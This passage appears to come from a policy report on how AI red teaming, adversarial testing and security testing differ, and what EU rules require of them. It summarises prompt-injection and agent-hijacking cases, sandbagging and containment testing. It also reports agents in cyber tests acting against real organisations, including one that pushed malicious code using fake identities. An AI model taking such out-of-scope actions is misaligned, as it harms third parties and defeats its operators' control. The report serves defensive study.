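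These cases show that a reader can't infer the type of evidence from the name of the team that produced it. Microsoft chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often a red team finds each kind of fault. Bullwinkel and colleagues do distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, which Microsoft leaves to other teams. Benchmarks measure harms that are already defined, while the red team also looks for new ones.

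### A tool that replays old attacks

Suppose a supplier offers the mail company "automated red teaming". The product sends the same 5,000 jailbreaks to the assistant every night and reports how many worked. This is adversarial testing in its simplest form rather than red teaming, because nobody pursues a goal or changes approach after a refusal. It is more like a vulnerability scan, which few security professionals would accept as a penetration test.

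CAISI's work with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much such a tool can miss. The strongest attack in a public test library succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model. They used some of the library's user tasks to develop the attacks and kept others for the final test, so that an attack could not succeed just by fitting one task. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

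Knowing which software a company used isn't enough to tell what kind of test it ran. For example, PyRIT, a free tool from Microsoft, can send stored prompts, but it can also run strategies that revise an attack in response to the model's answers.

A replay tool does make tests easy to repeat. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the attack success rate can differ between sessions, and recommend repeated runs to get a stable value.

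### A test without an attacker

In a capability evaluation, biologists might ask a model to plan a dangerous experiment after the developer has removed its safeguards. They want the best answer the model can give, so they may provide tools, let it try several times and point out its mistakes. There are no safeguards to get past and no system to break into, so the evaluation doesn't belong in any column of the table.

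CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* (2025), based on a workshop with researchers, officials and companies, says that many people use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. As a result, when a company reports that its red team got no useful help with a weapon, the report may not show whether the model was unable to help or refused. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief could train away refusals but would gain little from a model that was unable to help.

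A test that uses a model with safeguards removed can still be a test of safeguards rather than a capability evaluation. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI says it gave the UK institute "helpful-only" models, which lack certain guardrails. The institute used these models and other special access to search more efficiently for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's protections against biological misuse.

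CSET suggests that tests of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. Suppose the unguarded model gives useful answers to 60 of 100 dangerous questions and the guarded one to 3. The safeguards are clearly effective against the attacks in this test. If the unguarded model could answer only 4, we would learn almost nothing about the safeguards from the guarded model's score of 3.

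### The argument for separate requirements

The difficult cases suggest that a law or standard should avoid a general demand for "red teaming". The argument for naming each activity separately runs as follows:

1. Each activity misses faults that another finds.
2. A clean result from each supports a different claim.
3. A company can satisfy a rule that names only one activity with the cheapest version of it.
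4. Therefore, rules should name the activities separately.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for the claim about missed faults. It cites a review of 69 papers on red teams in cybersecurity and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because testers don't publish everything they do, and Microsoft's team found both kinds of fault. The claim is therefore true of the activities as people usually carry them out, but it doesn't show that one team can't do them all.

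The claim about clean results is stronger, because it follows from what the testers do. Thousands of clean attempts don't show who can read the weights, and a red team's failure to steal one letter doesn't give a failure rate. A regulator has to make a single decision about the product, but still needs to know which risks the evidence covers.

It is also plausible that a company would choose the least demanding test that satisfies a rule. If a rule asks only for red teaming, the mail company could run the replay tool overnight and say it had complied. The term can be ambiguous even within one document, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "red-teaming" in two senses. Naming all three activities would prevent a company from substituting one for another, but it could still do each of them badly. It could run one scan, replay one library and have an intern make one telephone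 call to the support desk. Only requirements on effort, access and skill can prevent this.

### Why separation could make testing worse

Attackers exploit weaknesses regardless of which department is responsible for them. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The testers then combined them with a prompt injection, and the complete attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

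If separate teams had tested ChatGPT Agent, one might have reported two apparently harmless software flaws and the other a success rate for prompt injection. Neither report would have described the attack that combined the flaws with prompt injection. This is the best argument against separate engagements, and it is also a reason to doubt that three good tests add up to a complete one. Sinha and colleagues make the general point that components secure on their own may be vulnerable in combination.

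A flaw in another OpenAI product, Workspace Agents, also crossed the boundary. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the security firm Zenity Labs found that a manipulated link could create an AI agent under an employee's account. The agent used the employee's permissions and checked the attacker's inbox for orders every five minutes. Zenity likened the flaw to cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link or page makes a logged-in user's browser send a command the user never intended. SecurityWeek reports that the flaw was disclosed on 4 June and fixed on 8 June. Testers who only sent hostile prompts to the model would probably have missed the flaw, and web testers unfamiliar with agents might have underestimated the damage.

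Opponents of separate requirements can also appeal to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. *AI Red Teaming*, by two of its officials (Spring and Bawa, 2024), argues that AI red teaming is part of AI testing and evaluation, which is itself part of software testing and evaluation. Spring and Bawa warn against building parallel processes when software testers have over four decades of experience. In their view, the supposedly special features of AI are familiar. Software had safety problems long before chatbots, and in the 1980s software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, killed several patients. Car brakes must cope with situations their designers did not foresee, and some software faults appear only by chance.

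Spring and Bawa go too far when they cite Rice's theorem as a sign that ordinary software is also unpredictable. The theorem is that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given interesting property. Engineers can still prove such properties for particular programs, but nobody can yet prove that a large language model will refuse to help with fraud.

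CISA's position that AI testing belongs under software testing also leaves open whether rules should name the activities. Software testing already has named parts, and Spring and Bawa list penetration testing, vulnerability scanning and configuration testing among the agency's services. They define AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party, which would exclude Microsoft's red team when it tests Microsoft's own products. A company could therefore accept CISA's position and still not know what it must do to meet a red-teaming requirement.

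Another objection is that fixed categories can keep testing practice from adapting. Sinha and colleagues reject the view that forcing AI red teaming into the structure of cybersecurity would hold it back while the technology is changing quickly. They note that security teams adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. But the same worry applies to a rule with three fixed categories. Microsoft's gender test and a capability evaluation already fall outside all three, and testers with a legal checklist may have little time left for a harm that nobody has named. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who propose a framework for describing attacks, concede that such frameworks are "often overly restrictive" and invite others to use only the parts they need.

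Cost is a particular problem for small developers. CSET notes that companies differ in their resources for red teaming and their access to security specialists. For three engagements, the mail company would have to negotiate three contracts, explain its product three times and provide three sets of test accounts. It might get better results by spending the same money on a single team that has time to learn how the product works.

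### One team with separate claims

A middle position is to let one team do all the work but require it to report what each kind of test supports. For the mail assistant, a combined report might make three claims:

- The testers examined the mail permissions, the stored answers and the attachment library. They found three flaws and confirmed the repairs.
- Hidden instructions made the assistant omit an important email in 12 of 3,000 attempts. The attackers saw its answers but not its weights.
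- Two testers who started with only a dental practice's address obtained a letter within three weeks. They did not try the search tool.

If the team combines a software flaw with a prompt injection, it reports the whole attack as a separate finding and links it to the claims it affects. This kind of report also makes gaps in testing easier to notice. If the team spent all its time on hostile prompts, it would have nothing to report about the mail permissions, an omission that could go unnoticed in a report that said only "we red-teamed the assistant".

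Testers carry knowledge from one task to the next, which complicates the arrangement in practice. A tester who has read the code for the support screen already knows that it has a button for adding addresses, so her phone call no longer shows what a stranger could discover. The team should therefore attack from outside before it reads the code, or state what the testers already knew.

A single team may not be enough for a developer of leading models. A foreign intelligence service could try to steal the models' weights, and few teams include experts in network intrusion, statistics and biology. Such a developer can afford to hire several teams, but some of the testers still need access to one another's findings, or nobody will look for attacks like the one on ChatGPT Agent.

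The better rule would therefore require separate answers but allow them to come from a single engagement. Developers would have to report what an attacker could compromise, how often specified behaviours fail under attack, and whether a team could reach a realistic goal. For a model that may have dangerous abilities, they would also have to report what it can do without its safeguards. This rule would preserve the strongest part of the argument for separation, the difference between the claims, and let testers change their methods as attacks change. The mail company could still answer all of the questions with an afternoon's work, unless the rule also specified how much testing an answer needs.

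## Setting the scope and depth of a test

A reader needs to know the scope and depth of a test to judge its result. Scope is the range of system parts, harms, attackers, languages and uses that the test covers. Depth is how hard the testers try, which depends on their access, skill, time and computing power, and on how long they persist after an attack fails.

A tool that sends 5,000 old jailbreaks in 40 languages has a wide scope but very little depth. Two specialists who spend two months on the program that holds the mail assistant's sending key test a small part of the product in depth. Neither test can replace the other. The specialists learn nothing about the support desk, and a jailbreak that fails in all 40 languages when the tool sends it may work in English after somebody spends an hour rewording it.

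### From the threat model to the test plan

The threat model largely determines the scope and depth of a test. The scope comes from its list of attackers and things to protect, and the minimum depth comes from its estimate of each attacker's access and resources. If the mail company expects amateur fraudsters with ordinary accounts, its testers need at least an ordinary account and a few days to try attacks. If it also expects a dishonest employee, someone has to test with an employee's login.

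Testers often need more access than the attacker because they have less time. A criminal group can study the assistant for a year. Testers with three weeks can make up some of the difference by reading the source code, where they may learn in a day what an outsider would take months to work out. They may also find flaws that no outsider would find, so their report should state what access each finding required.

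The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, applies the same logic. Developers who sign it agree to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could in the relevant risk scenario, and to test the model as they expect it to be used, including with the tools it will have. A developer that plans to sell a model as an agent with a web browser therefore can't test it only in a chat window without a browser.

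Greater capability is one reason to test more. A model that can't write working malware doesn't need a month of attacks on its malware safeguards. A more capable successor that can write it does need testing for that harm, and attackers have a reason to spend more effort on it. In its first year, AISI focused on systems that were likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

A wider release also calls for a deeper and broader test. Suppose the mail assistant leaks a letter once in 100,000 requests. That would mean one leak every hundred days if the twenty partner firms make 1,000 requests a day between them, but 50 leaks a day if the public makes 5 million. Testers need much larger samples to detect a rate that low. The public also brings languages and uses that the partner firms never tried, so the scope has to grow as well.

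Irreversible release calls for the most caution, because the developer can't repair what the testers missed. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in regulation. If a model's weights can be downloaded, testers also have to try training it further, since anyone with a copy can do that. In October 2026, AISI assessed one safeguard for such models, removing dangerous material from the training data of models that work with proteins. It found the method effective but not necessarily durable against further training, a weakness that testers would have missed if they had only queried the published models.

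With a fixed budget, more scope means less depth. A team with sixty working days can spend five days on each of twelve languages or twenty days on each of three. A reasonable compromise is to run quick tests across the whole scope, then spend the remaining time where those tests revealed problems or where a failure would do the most harm.

### What testers can see and change

Testers' access to a model varies in ways that the word "access" conceals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

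| Access | What testers can do | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Can find jailbreaks and dangerous abilities before release | Results depend heavily on the testers' choice of prompts |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values and train the model further on their own data | More accurate estimates of ability, and more kinds of attack | Can reveal trade secrets such as the model's size and design |
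| White-box | See and change all internal signals, and control how further training adjusts the weights | Can uncover behaviour that prompting misses entirely | Gives a dishonest tester the best chance of reconstructing the model |

Grey-box testers may see some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They can use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to begin its answer in a certain way, instead of asking thousands of times and counting. Further training can also help testers by bringing out an ability that the model has but does not normally show.

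The paper classes access to "helpful-only" models, which lack refusal training, as black-box because testers still see only the outputs. This is consistent, but it puts tests of safeguards and tests of ability in the same category. A report on access should therefore state separately how much of the model's internals testers could see and which safeguards were on.

How much access testers need depends on the claim they want to support. To show that a safeguard fails, they may need only the model's answers. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or contains no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Charnock and colleagues consider black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

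Testers also need information. The paper lists four kinds: the training data, the configuration of the finished system, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. A developer can disclose each in more or less detail. For example, OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. This is better than nothing, but METR could have learned more from the full internal report, such as whether OpenAI had tested only with the safeguards on.

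Giving testers more access creates risks for the developer. Testers may leak working jailbreaks or reveal the developer's methods to a competitor they also work for. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard precautions such as temporary accounts, access limited to what the work requires, and logs of the testers' activity. Testers can also examine a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. More elaborate tools for private access exist, but they are not yet efficient enough for companies to rely on at scale.

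The paper suggests that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already agree to outside tests that no law requires. This is weak support, because a company that volunteers for a week of black-box testing would not necessarily gain from a month of white-box testing. The argument about missed dangers is more convincing.

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels, and suggest when each might be suitable:

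- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in ability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the results.

The last condition is more demanding than it looks. If outside testing before release has any purpose, the decision to release should depend at least partly on it, so AL3 would be the normal level for leading models. The matching of these levels to terms in the EU code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes) is the paper's own interpretation.

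The paper treats time as a separate aspect of access. Extra information is less useful in a short test because testers don't have time to use it. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since testers can use the model's internal probabilities to get a precise estimate from fewer samples. But testers with only black-box access will probably not find a well-hidden backdoor, however much they know about the training data.

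### The EU code on effort and outside testers

The EU code is more detailed than most rules about how much effort a test needs. Its Appendix 3 covers tests for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods to reduce the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, including the risk that the model deliberately performs badly in the test (sandbagging). Developers can give the model more computing time, better tools or further training. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do, so the minimum depends on the threat model. If those misusers include a state laboratory that could retrain stolen weights, brief prompting won't be enough.

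Under Appendix 3.3, developers must test safeguards, including under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking or attacks that retrain the model. The breadth and depth of these tests depend on how much the claim that risk is acceptable relies on the safeguards. This is sensible, because a filter matters most when it is the public's only protection from a capable model. Developers must also consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective.

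Under Appendix 3.4 of the code, testers should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate, a widely used test method of the tester's own design, or three years of work in the field. Where appropriate, testers should also have access to the model's internals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computing power to repeat their runs, and engineers to find software faults that make a model look weaker than it is.

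The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a testing period that suits most risks and methods. In those four weeks or so, the testers have to design or adapt the test, fix its faults, run it and analyse the results. Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days as a requirement in one passage, but the code's wording allows a shorter test if the developer can justify it.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside testers in addition to the developer's own, with two exceptions. One applies if the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Without outside testers' express permission, the developer may not store or analyse what they send to the model, because it could otherwise train the model on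 their questions.

The other exception is for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an earlier one, as defined in Appendix 2. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light-weight tests of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error, and must have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. If the old model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

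This exception saves effort on minor updates, but it also allows a model that never went through the full assessment to serve as the reference if it was on the market before the code was published. The developer must still know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but a lack of such grounds is less reassuring when nobody has examined the model closely.

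### How long outside testers have had

The periods that developers have disclosed vary widely around the code's example of four weeks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, collected many of them from published reports and a survey of companies. They concern models released in 2025:

| Model | Time for outside testers | Deepest access disclosed |
|---|---|---|
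| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Less than a week for AISI and for Apollo Research | Queries to a version from before release |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Over two weeks, at most three | Helpful-only or base model without filters |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Over three weeks, at most five | Queries with the safety filters off |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Over five weeks | Helpful-only or base model without filters |

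The figure for Claude comes from Charnock and colleagues and covers two particular testers, while the other figures give the longest period any outside tester had, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. In the table, only Grok 4's period clearly exceeds the code's example. All the access in the right-hand column is black-box in Charnock and colleagues' terms.

A week is enough to find obvious faults. Testers can run existing tests and try known jailbreaks, but they rarely have time to build a new test or repeat a failed one. Finding no faults in a week is weak evidence that the system is safe.

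In 2026, some outside testers had no access to certain models. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In September, it said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, the British AI minister announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The House of Commons committee lists the lack of legal powers to demand access as one of the gaps in British regulation.

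### When to stop and when to test again

Testers should decide before they begin what will end the test. Otherwise they may stop when the results happen to suit them. Suppose the mail assistant fails in 1% of attempts, and the testers want to report 300 clean attempts in a row. A single planned series of 300 has only about a 5% chance of being clean. But if the testers continue until they get such a run, they will eventually succeed, after about 1,900 attempts on average. Readers can discount the result only if the report includes all the attempts.

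A test can also end early for good reasons. AISI has published optstop, a tool that continues a test where the result is still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves computing power for harder questions. The stopping rule is still fixed in advance and doesn't depend on whether the testers like the result.

Limits on computing power can also produce misleading results. Standard tests cap how much computing an AI agent may use on a task, so an agent may fail only because it reached the cap. AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured ability, and even how fast the leading models appear to improve. Testers should therefore try several caps and report them. If the success rate is still rising at the highest cap, the result is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

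Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer apply to the released version. But testing only the final model leaves little time for repairs, so most developers would do best to run the long search for dangerous abilities on an early snapshot, then a shorter test of the safeguards on the release candidate.

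Some companies already work this way. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions of GPT-5 and the final candidates, and xAI released the same version of Grok 4 that the last round of testers had examined. To prove that two versions are identical, a company can record a hash of each file. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The mail company would need hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the filter settings, because a change to any of them can alter the assistant's behaviour.

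After release, somebody has to decide which changes call for new tests. Under the European Commission's code, developers define trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life. A trigger may be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training, a wider group of users or a new tool. Poor results, a serious incident or problems in use can lead to a deeper assessment. This approach is strong because it includes changes outside the model. If the mail company lets its assistant open calendar invitations, strangers get a new way to send it text, even though the weights and the system prompt stay the same.

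### Containing the test

A scope must also specify what the test may not touch. In a penetration test, the rules of engagement set these limits. Human testers can read the rules and may be prosecuted for ignoring them, but an AI agent under test doesn't have those reasons to comply. In 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had acted against outside systems or people during tests.

In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI has since changed its training and its tests. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its leading models without live internet access, separates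 the machines they run on from the internet, and monitors all internal use that involves tools. It concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. It attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its coding model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*.

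AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents were meant to attack only the simulated network, but the report records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

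In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, although some actions had limited effects. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour.

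Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, went beyond the task. This shouldn't be taken as the model's general rate of misconduct, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and the runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within its limits, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

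AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of their isolated environment to get online. Earlier that month, AISI had described using leading models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. Such a search finds settings that differ from what staff intended, so it would probably not have flagged access they had granted deliberately. Staff had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and AISI admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Containment therefore needs its own triggers for retesting, and the introduction of a new model should be one of them.

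AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after three changes. It now tightly controls internet access, which staff have to justify for each test. Monitors watch each test while it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope. AISI also redesigned its tests and now checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

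These restrictions may make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access may fail at something that a criminal could do with the same model and a browser, so the test would underestimate the danger. Testers can partly address this by allowing access to a list of permitted sites or by simulating the outside world. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had, and this time the whole test took place in a simulation. However, a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently in it.

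On 12 October, the UK's AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices and controls it thinks developers most urgently need. AISI argues that progress has outpaced several methods of managing risk, and that dangers now appear while developers are still building a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, likewise describes the proposals as addressing gaps that appear during training and evaluation. If AISI is right, a test plan needs to start before there is a release candidate. AISI hopes to develop the practices with the industry rather than impose requirements, and says they could later inform formal standards.

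Four days later, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. The practices concern control incidents, the agencies' term for cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary security incident. Actions caused by a prompt injection don't count as uninstructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The mail company would therefore treat a letter forwarded because of hidden text as a security incident, and one the assistant forwarded without instruction as a control incident.

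The agencies advise operators to give an agent only the access its task requires, to limit its network connections to a strict list, and to assume it will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a test should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Before agents restart after an incident, staff should check that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism all work.

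The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or escape their environment. This is probably the most realistic test of containment available, but if an attack succeeds, a capable model has reached the internet. The agencies therefore advise using AI systems for such attacks only where actions outside the scope couldn't harm critical systems, which in practice requires a second barrier behind the one being tested.

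### A one-page scope for the mail assistant

Suppose the partner trial is over, and the mail company plans its last tests before it opens the assistant to the public in English and Polish. Anyone will be able to buy an account, and the search tool is still untested. The page that the company and the testers sign might contain this table:

| | Security testing | Adversarial testing | Red-team exercise |
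|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Mailbox keys, stored answers, support screen, search tool's permissions, access to the weights | Writing fraudulent letters; leaving out emails because of hidden instructions | One letter in a fictitious dental practice's mailbox |
| Attacker | A thief with a customer account; a dishonest employee | An amateur fraudster; a stranger who can send mail or publish a web page | A stranger without an account |
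| Access | Source code, settings, two customer accounts and one support account | Answers only at first, then the filters' scores as well; some runs with the filters off | The practice's address and the company's website; a customer login after ten days if the team is stuck |
| People and time | Two testers for 10 working days | An engineer and a fraud investigator for 15 working days | Three testers for 20 working days |
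| Effort | Scan everything, then try to exploit the worst findings | 3,000 planned attempts per behaviour, half in Polish, then adaptive attacks | At least two routes, starting with the search tool |
| End of test | All targets examined, or time runs out | Planned attempts complete and time for adaptive attacks spent | Letter obtained, or time runs out |

The red team takes 60 of the 110 working days because the previous team ran out of time before it reached the search tool. The red team doesn't see the source code or the other testers' findings until it finishes its own work.

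The security and adversarial testers work on a copy of the assistant with invented mail, on a server that can't deliver messages to the outside world. The attacker model that writes hostile prompts can connect only to this copy. The red team works on the live service, but it may write only to the fictitious practice and the support desk, and may publish test pages only on a website that the company owns. An engineer watches every automated run and can stop it. Any contact with a real customer's data stops the test until the head of security agrees to resume.

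The page also lists what the company has chosen to leave out of the test. The company won't test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights, because it can't afford a realistic test and the model is no more capable than several that anyone can download. It won't test any other languages, so it won't advertise the assistant in them. The staff who test ordinary quality will check for accidental mix-ups between patients with the same name.

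The testers record the hashes of the version they receive. If the developers change the system prompt or a filter before launch, the testers repeat the planned attempts overnight. A new model requires repeating all the adversarial testing, and a new tool or a change to the support desk's powers requires a permissions check and another red-team exercise. If the developers make any of these changes in the last week before launch, the company has to postpone the launch or omit the change.

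## What AI laws and standards require

The mail company chose what to put on its one-page scope. Few AI laws would have required it to test anything, because most cover either developers of the largest models or systems used for sensitive decisions such as hiring. The rules also differ in which activity they specify, whether anyone can enforce them and who sees the results. A short summary can make a duty to test look much like a duty to publish a description of one's tests, but a developer can fulfil the second by truthfully reporting that it tested very little.

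### Two duties in Article 55

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or widely used that their failures could harm society at large. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The working group chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under Article 55. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and want the Commission to update the threshold.

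Paragraph 1(a) requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The Act does not define adversarial testing. Annex XI, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, gives red teaming as an example, so the legal term covers open searches for unknown dangers as well as measured attacks on one behaviour. The article sets no minimum number of attempts or acceptable failure rate.

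It doesn't set a time for the test either. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114* is more specific. It states that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before first placing it on the market, and that the adversarial testing may be internal or independent. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

Paragraph 1(d) separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It doesn't specify a test, so a company may choose its method, but it could hardly know that its protection was adequate without security testing. Documenting jailbreak attempts may help a developer to meet 1(a), but it doesn't count towards 1(d).

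Both duties have applied to providers since 2 August 2025. Companies that placed a model on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can demand the test documentation, but it must keep trade secrets confidential, and Article 55 gives the public no right to see the results.

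### The code's two uses of "red-teaming"

Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The code's safety and security chapter is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, though xAI signed only this chapter and Meta refused to sign any of it.

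Measure 3.2 of the European Commission's chapter, on model evaluations, lists "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" as one example of a method, alongside question sets, benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Red-teaming here means attacking a model to find out what it will do. A signatory may choose other methods if they suit the model and the risk, but it must include some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities.

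In Appendix 4.5 of the code, "red-teaming" instead means trying to get into the developer's network or buildings. Signatories agree to "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" to check who can gain access and to find gaps in security. This report calls that security testing, or a red-team exercise if the team pursues a goal such as copying the model's weights. Jailbreaking the model would not satisfy this part of the code. The appendix also includes outside security reviews if the company lacks expertise, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and periodic integrity tests of staff. A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

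The code's security commitments don't apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This exception is reasonable for theft, since a thief could download the more capable model instead. But Article 55 contains no such exception, so it is unclear how much protection the Commission could still require for the less capable model.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on the model and their risk assessment before placing it on the market. Small companies may include less detail. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

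Outside evaluators have a better chance of publishing their findings after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. A signatory may not take legal action against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules. It also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless the case is exceptional, for example because the finding would itself increase the danger. These terms are valuable to independent testers but come too late to influence the first release.

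### High-risk systems under Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

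If the mail company sold a version of its assistant that sorted job applications, that version would probably be high-risk, and an applicant who hid white text in a CV would be attempting manipulation that Article 15 covers. The ordinary assistant's work, writing to plumbers and tenants, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into use, against metrics and thresholds they set themselves beforehand. Article 15 specifies what the system must withstand. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. It must keep dated and signed test reports in its technical file, which market surveillance authorities may inspect. Businesses that buy the system receive instructions that state its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

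These duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In December 2026, therefore, Article 15 does not yet bind a company that uses a large model to reject job applicants, although Article 55 already binds the model's developer.

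### Voluntary access in the United States

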